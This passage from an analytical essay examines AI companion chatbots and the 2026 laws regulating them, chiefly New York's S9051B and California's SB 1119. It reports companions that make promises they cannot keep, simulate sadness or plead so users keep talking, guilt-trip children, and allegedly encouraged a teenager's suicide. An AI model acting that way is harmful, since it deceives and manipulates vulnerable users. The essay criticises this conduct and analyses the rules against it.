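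A promise of exclusivity would be false in the most obvious sense, because the same model is affectionate with other subscribers. The provider also can't guarantee that the relationship will last, since it may retire the model next year. People usually expect exclusivity to be mutual, so if Tomas swears there is nobody else, Denise may feel disloyal when a colleague asks her out. OpenAI's rule on real-world ties is meant to prevent that harm, which would remain even if she ran Tomas for free on her own laptop.

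Tomas could say something like, "I can't promise that, Denise. I'm software, and lots of people talk to the same system. But nobody else has a Tomas who knows about your mum's garden. What's brought this on tonight?" This would be better than replying that he is an AI and cannot form relationships, which, after two years of endearments, would make Denise feel as if she were suddenly talking to someone else.

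This reply refuses at once and briefly gives the reason. The comfort it offers is true as long as the company doesn't let other users copy Denise's character. It doesn't promise that her conversations are private, and Tomas shouldn't promise that if staff can read them or the company trains new models on them. The question at the end matters because Denise's reason for asking is unclear. For example, she may have read that the company is closing, or had a row with her daughter.

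If she explains that she wants a wedding scene for the story they have been writing, Tomas can make the vow inside the story, because she set up the scene and can end it. Refusing her would be the kind of mistake keyword filters make. If she says that she has stopped seeing her sister because Tomas is enough, he should step out of the role, tell her plainly that he can't replace her sister, and ask what happened between them. If she is in despair, he should stay in the conversation while helping her reach someone. OpenAI tells its models never to quit a discussion about mental health.

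Denise might also answer that Tomas already promised last spring, and under older rules he may have. He shouldn't deny it or invent a change of heart. He can say that it was a promise he couldn't keep, and the company should add, in its own name, that it has changed what its characters may say. She may still be angry, and her complaint would be fair, because the company kept charging her for her subscription while its character made promises that nobody there intended to keep.

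## What the law forbids companions to offer

From 1 January 2027, New York law will forbid companies to let an AI character tell a New Yorker like Denise that they have a relationship, unless the company has checked that she is an adult. After the check, the same law lets Tomas promise her anything. Most laws on AI companions similarly limit what companions may offer children, but require little of an adult's companion beyond disclosing that it is software and responding properly when someone mentions suicide.

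### Features barred for children

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law, S9051B, on 28 October 2026. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) defines a covered companion as any generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". That probably includes ChatGPT, since a system doesn't have to be marketed as a friend to count. The law exempts systems that businesses use internally, and tools for customer service, research or technical help that can't talk about anything else.

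New York's law bars companies from offering twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature to anyone they know to be under 18 or whose age they haven't checked. California's SB 1119, or Adam's Law, overlaps with much of it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026, and most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027. The table compares New York's rules on emotion, flattery, memory and sex with the nearest Californian ones, which are taken from the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

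| Subject | New York bars | California's rule for children |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings | Suggesting that the companion is human, alive or has human emotions | No claiming to be human, sentient, conscious or capable of emotion |
| Relationship | Stating or implying a personal or professional relationship, or a role of authority | No romantic interest, and no claim to understand the child through a special relationship |
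| Emotional appeals | Emotional appeals and personal opinions, even if the user asks for them | No encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support |
| Questions about feelings | Unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions | No direct equivalent |
| Flattery | Any flattery or sycophancy | No excessive praise out of proportion to the context |
| Memory | Using health or personal details from an earlier session, or from more than twelve hours ago | Off until a parent turns it on, with some leeway from age 16 |
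| Sex | Producing, describing or facilitating sexually explicit conduct | No obscene or sexual abuse material, including sexual deepfakes |

Four of New York's other five categories cover deceiving minors about whether the companion is a machine, promoting self-harm or drug abuse, encouraging secrecy or isolation, and putting engagement ahead of safety. The fifth covers any other feature simulating companionship that the attorney general adds by regulation.

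California requires "reasonable measures" to prevent the behaviour, whereas New York bans any feature that produces it "at any point" in a conversation. The Future of Privacy Forum, a data-protection nonprofit, worries that one stray sentence might make a company liable, according to *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026).

Both laws would stop a companion from telling thirteen-year-old Josie that it loves her, a restriction the argument from weak agency supports. But New York also restricts a companion's use of everyday things a child has told it earlier. If Josie says on Monday that she has fallen out with a friend, her companion can't use that on Tuesday to ask how things are going. Brinsa repeats a more alarming example from the Forum, in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar with peanuts in it. The companion might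 have to answer as if it didn't know about the allergy. There is little evidence for such a strict rule. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial with adults, memory made little difference to most outcomes. California's approach of leaving the decision mainly to parents seems better.

New York's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, plus damages, refunds, the company's profits from the violation, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) reports that users can't sue under the law themselves and that an approval memo accompanying the bill might still change the start date.

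In California, public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children can also sue over actual harm, but if the harm is financial, it must exceed $1,000. A teenager who spent $600 to stop a character from leaving her could not sue over that loss and would have to rely on a prosecutor to bring a case.

An analysis by the California State Assembly records a complaint that SB 1119 would impose disproportionate costs on start-ups. The enacted law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from independent audits until 2032. This helps small firms, but most makers of specialist companion apps probably earn less than that, so until then the audits will mainly cover companies that make general chatbots.

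#### Other states and Congress

Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) report in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* that twelve states had passed companion laws by September 2026, and that all but New York and Rhode Island gave minors extra protection. These protections typically cover sexual content, emotional manipulation and parental controls. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states, so many more laws could follow.

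Connecticut's law is unusually strict. It forbids companies from offering a companion to minors if they could reasonably foresee that it is capable of certain harmful interactions. Almost any language model can produce harmful responses, so a cautious company might exclude children altogether. Governor Newsom vetoed a California bill, AB 1064, in 2025 because he feared that result. In his veto message, reproduced in a California Legislature analysis, he called the interactions the bill targeted abhorrent but said he wanted a law that didn't effectively ban minors from using the technology.

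The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks for everyone. The states have acted "in lieu of federal action", LaCasse writes in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. President Trump has warned them not to regulate AI, although his December 2025 order exempted child safety from its proposed federal override of state AI laws.

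Regulators have also used older powers. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test companions and make money from users' engagement. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under their consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT hurt children and deceived adults, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

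### Saying that it is software

California's earlier companion law, SB 243, has applied to adults and children since January 2026. Under the text in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), a company must tell users that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. New York's 2025 companion law, which is separate from S9051B, requires a reminder at the start of a session and at least every three hours thereafter, according to AGG's *Nationwide Wave Ahead*. All twelve states require some disclosure. Washington goes furthest, requiring companies to prevent their chatbots from expressly telling users of any age that they are human.

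The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule that starts in August 2026. If a system talks directly to people, the company must design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious.

Disclosure fits both the case for adult choice and Satz's concern about weak agency, because both sides agree that buyers should know what they are buying. But the disclosures these laws require mostly repeat what adults already know. Ruth has never thought her character was human. She might learn more from being told that the company had tuned him to keep her talking, or that it could replace him, but the laws require neither disclosure.

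### When a user may be suicidal

SB 243 forbids a company to run a companion unless it has a procedure for preventing content about suicide or self-harm and for referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. The company must publish the procedure, and from July 2027 it must report each year how many referrals it made. All twelve states require something similar. Oregon's law also requires clinical best practice to guide what happens when someone keeps talking about suicide after receiving a helpline number.

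Adam's Law requires more of companies whose users are children. If a company decides there is a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm, it must either connect the child directly to a helpline or alert a linked parent, provided that alerting the parent wouldn't put the child in serious danger.

These duties resemble Satz's guaranteed place in the lifeboat. Colin gets the protection whether or not he would have paid for it, and he can't trade it away for a cheaper subscription. In most of the state laws, these duties are the strongest protection for adults. But the annual count of referrals is a poor measure of whether they work. A company could report a high count because it detects distress early, its users are unusually unhappy, or it shows a helpline number to anyone who types the word "die".

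### Pressure to stay and spend

Two rules in SB 1119 address companions that exploit attachment. A company must take reasonable measures to stop a companion from discouraging breaks or suggesting that a child needs to return often, and from requesting gifts or purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". Tobey and colleagues say that state protections for minors also generally cover manipulative engagement, such as offering points or rewards. The affection score of xAI's companion Ani looks like a good example.

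Brinsa reports that the sponsor's memo for New York's law, S9051B, describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users cast them aside, so that the users feel guilty and keep talking. The law stops applying to a user once the company has checked that she is an adult, so it would then let Ruth's character plead with her every night. Weak agency doesn't explain this difference well, because the objection to pleading at goodbye was that it works against a decision someone has just made, and adults make those decisions too.

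European law protects adults too. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behaviour, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. One plea that keeps Colin up for another minute and a half would hardly meet this test, but a year of such pleas might if he could show that they made him lose his job or his savings.

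The Act also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a person's social or economic situation. That list doesn't clearly include loneliness, so the man in DiPaola and Calo's example, who starts drinking and grows attached to a chatbot, might fall outside the protected groups.

China's internet regulator published broader draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025. The draft would forbid emotional manipulation and designs that aim to replace social contact or create dependence. Services would have to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, hand a conversation to a human when someone threatened suicide, and let users leave without obstruction. The farewell experiments support the last requirement, which would cover adults.

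National rules took effect in 2026. The discussions that Yuan and colleagues collected suggest that such rules can harm users who had no complaint about pleading, since those users lost their companions too.

#### Advertising and continuity

Adam's Law bans using personal information from the chat to target advertisements at a child. It allows labelled advertisements based on the child's "expressed interest in goods or services" during the session. If Josie says she hates her skin, the company can't use that to advertise a cream to her, but if she says she wants a cream, it can. The law doesn't fully separate advertising from personal talk, because Josie may say both things in the same sentence. The ban also doesn't protect adults.

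Charging adults to keep an existing companion gets even less attention, and it isn't among the common themes that Tobey and colleagues find in the twelve state laws. General European consumer law comes closer to what Radin's theory supports. A 2019 directive on digital content requires companies to give users reasonable notice of any change that has more than a minor negative effect on them, and to let them end the contract. European data protection law also lets people take with them the data they have provided. That should cover Colin's side of his conversations, but probably not the character, which he would find hardest to replace.

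### What adults may still buy

Adults who prove their age can still buy simulated love, erotic role-play and unlimited flattery in New York and California. Neither state's companion laws contain anything like the expressive objection, such as the concern that a catalogue of obedient girlfriends lowers women's standing. Rules on imitating real people are mostly found in other laws, such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which protects a person's voice and likeness from unauthorised copying.

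Whether the user pays also matters surprisingly little. New York's law applies to anyone who "provides" a covered companion to a user, so a charity that gave Josie a loving character for free would break it, as would a subscription app. Somebody running a model for herself at home seems to fall outside the law, since nobody is providing it to her. Legislators have therefore acted mainly on objections to the service itself, which apply even when it is free. They have done much less about the terms of sale, even though most of what is wrong with paid listening is in those terms.

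### Free speech

American companies argue that the First Amendment's limits on government control of speech protect what their chatbots write. Courts haven't decided whether this is right. In May 2025 the judge hearing the Florida mother's case against Character.AI declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, and the parties later moved to settle.

If the output does count as speech, some of New York's rules are much more likely than others to survive a constitutional challenge. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Supreme Court let states keep sexual material from minors even when adults may buy it. But in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), it struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, and held that states have no general power to decide which ideas children may be exposed to. The ban on personal opinions looks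 the most vulnerable. A companion that says "I like the second verse" when a pupil asks whether her poem works has arguably broken the law. A court could strike down that rule and keep the others.

Industry groups also object to the vagueness. Sepe (2026), in *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379*, predicts that companies will withhold useful features for fear of breaking an unclear rule. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier version of the bill would cover tutoring and language-learning tools. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who does not lobby for the companies, told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

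Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the state Assembly, answered the opposition by citing the death of Adam Raine, a teenager whose parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. He said lawmakers could no longer tell parents that they weren't taking children's safety seriously, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. The case is a good reason for the rules on self-harm and secrecy, but it doesn't show that a companion should be barred from saying it likes a poem.

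A better reply is that the state is regulating how a product treats a child, not which ideas she may encounter. Josie can still read a novel in which a robot falls in love. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet supporting an earlier version, describes that version as targeting features that simulate companionship. The reply works well for the rules on memory and engagement, which concern the product's design, but less well for flattery and opinions, which consist entirely of words.

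Sepe would apply the law only to children under 13, so that teenagers keep their access to information. That would leave Josie unprotected, as the main federal law on children's online privacy already does. Setting the cut-off at 13 for general information and 18 for romance would address most of his concern and still protect her.

Disclosure rules raise a different problem because they compel companies to speak. In November 2026, the trade group NetChoice sued New York over a law requiring warning labels on social media, arguing that the state was turning websites into its mouthpieces (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*). The Supreme Court has long allowed states to require companies to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about their products. A notice that a companion is software should easily pass that test. A notice that companions damage users' relationships would be harder to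 defend because the evidence is mixed.

### Proving one's age

Neither New York nor California lets a company assume that a user is an adult. In New York, a company may take a user's word that she is under 18, but needs more than her word that she is an adult. In California, a company that doesn't determine a user's age must give her the children's protections. Ruth, who is seventy, would have to prove that she is an adult before her character could flirt with her.

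In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counts age verification among the ineffective ideas that legislators have copied from social media rules. Ambrose prefers parental controls, transparency and narrower safeguards. Parental controls would help if Josie's father used them, but he already pays for an app whose conversations he never sees.

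Both states have tried to limit the intrusion. New York's fallback rules require a company to offer more than one way to prove age, including one that doesn't need government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. The company must delete the information immediately afterwards, unless another law requires it to be kept. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that California relies first on an age bracket that the phone's operating system passes to the app. Ruth's companion company would learn only that she is 18 or over. But the bracket is no more reliable than the age somebody entered when setting up the phone.

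NetChoice has also brought a constitutional challenge to age checks, suing to block New York's SAFE for Kids Act, which restricts addictive social media feeds (Dickerson (2026), in *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*). S9051B borrows that Act's methods for checking age, but has its own fallback rules that would apply if the Act's regulations weren't in effect.

Recent rulings have favoured the states. The Supreme Court upheld age checks for pornographic websites in 2025, and in June 2026 a federal appeals court sided with Ohio over its social media law for minors. Masnick and Gellis, in *netchoice*, a collection of posts on the website Techdirt, criticise both decisions and warn that age checks are spreading well beyond pornography. New York's law supports their warning. It requires proof of age before a general chatbot may offer an opinion or remember last week's conversation,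 which goes further than requiring it for explicit material.

New York defines a protected minor as someone the company actually knows to be under 18, so a company that used a permitted method for the required age check and wrongly classed a fifteen-year-old as an adult would seem to have obeyed the law. With error rates like the one reported for ChatGPT's age estimates, many children could legally receive the adult version. Regulators could limit this by refusing to approve inaccurate methods.

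Privacy law can also support age checks. In April 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the maker of Replika, €5 million. The authority found that Luka lacked a legal basis for processing users' data and had no effective way to keep minors out, although it claimed to exclude them. An age check would have intruded on users' privacy, but without one Luka collected intimate conversations from anyone who signed up, including children.
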